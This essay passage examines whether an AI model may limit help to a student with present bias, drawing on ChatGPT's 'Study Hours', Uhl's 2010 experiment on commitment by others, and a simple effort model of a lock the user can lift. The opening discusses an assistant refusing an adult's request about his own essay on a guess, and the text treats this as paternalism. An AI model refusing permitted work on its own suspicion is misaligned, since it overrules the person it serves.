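An assistant that refuses the student's request because it suspects present bias could be accused of paternalism, since it is overruling an adult about his own essay based on a guess. The accusation is weaker if he turned on the restriction himself and can turn it off, because the assistant is then following his own instruction.

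Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, reports that OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds already has "Study Hours", which turn on a mode that guides students towards solutions instead of supplying them. Either the teenager or a parent can choose the hours, and the assistant behaves the same way whether the student set the limit on himself or a parent imposed it.

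*Do Self-Committers Mind Commitment by Others?* (Uhl, 2010) reports an earlier experiment, on early rising, that tested whether people care about this difference. It matched 190 students in Jena in pairs. After the students had made all their decisions, a random draw picked one from each pair, who could return to the laboratory the next morning for a reward. Arriving between 6.00 and 6.15 earned €17.50, and the reward fell in steps to €4 for the latest arrivals. Before the draw, each student chose an arrival time and decided whether to be bound to it, in which case arriving later would earn nothing. They also made the same decision for another student, without knowing what that student had chosen.

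Finally, each student could reward or punish the person who had decided for them, by adding up to €2.50 to that person's €5 or taking up to €2.50 away. This cost the student 10 cents for every 50 cents of change. They stated in advance what they would do if the other person bound them and if the other person left them free:

| Students who | Number | Average change if bound by the other person | Average change if left free |
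|---|---|---|---|
| Bound themselves | 55 | +€0.49 | +€0.64 |
| Kept their freedom | 133 | −€0.06 | +€1.12 |

(Two students had chosen the latest time, so the question did not arise for them.)

People who bound themselves seemed neither to mind nor to prefer being bound by someone else. The difference between their two averages could easily be chance (p = 0.367), and with only 55 people the experiment could have missed a moderate preference in either direction. If they had cared only about getting up on time, they should have paid more to the person who bound them. Uhl suggests they liked the result but also felt that people should not interfere with one another's freedom. Just over half of them left the other student free.

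The larger group had a much clearer view. Averaged over all 188 students, someone who bound everybody would have gained about 10 cents, and someone who left everybody free about 98 cents. This is a reason for assistants to offer such a lock rather than impose it. The result applies only to small sums and to plans that people had just made themselves. An assistant that also chose the student's goals would need a stronger justification.

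Leaving the choice to users doesn't help those who are naive about their present bias, and those who do bind themselves may do it badly. Uhl cites an experiment by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch in which students set their own deadlines for three pieces of coursework. The deadlines improved their grades, but students whose lecturer had spaced the deadlines evenly did better still.

A lock that the student can lift with some effort partly allows for nights when he really needs a draft. Suppose that lifting it at night requires a tedious procedure that takes 2 units of effort. With a β of 0.7, the present-biased student feels that finished text is better by 8 − 0.7 × 10 = 1, so he doesn't bother. If the effort of writing has risen to 13, the student gains 3 from the text, so he goes through the procedure and is still better off by 1.

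Compared with an outright refusal, this procedure reduces the exhausted student's loss from 3 to 2 and does not harm the present-biased student. It is better than complying when p is above one half, since its expected loss is (1 − p) × 2 and the expected loss from complying is p × 2. It works because the exhausted student's wish is stronger. If the effort had risen only to 11, both students would gain 1 by their own reckoning at 11 p.m., and both would give up.

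None of this helps if the system ignores the setting. Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* describes a Facebook user with health anxiety who repeatedly asked to see less distressing medical content and kept receiving it. Companies are now giving people more control over their feeds, and Bluesky lets them switch algorithms. In the student's case, a developer could test the restriction by comparing how often the assistant gives full drafts after 9 p.m. with it on and off. She could also count how often he lifts it at night and leaves it off the next morning, which would probably mean he has changed his mind about it. If he usually turns it back on at breakfast, he still wants it when he is rested.
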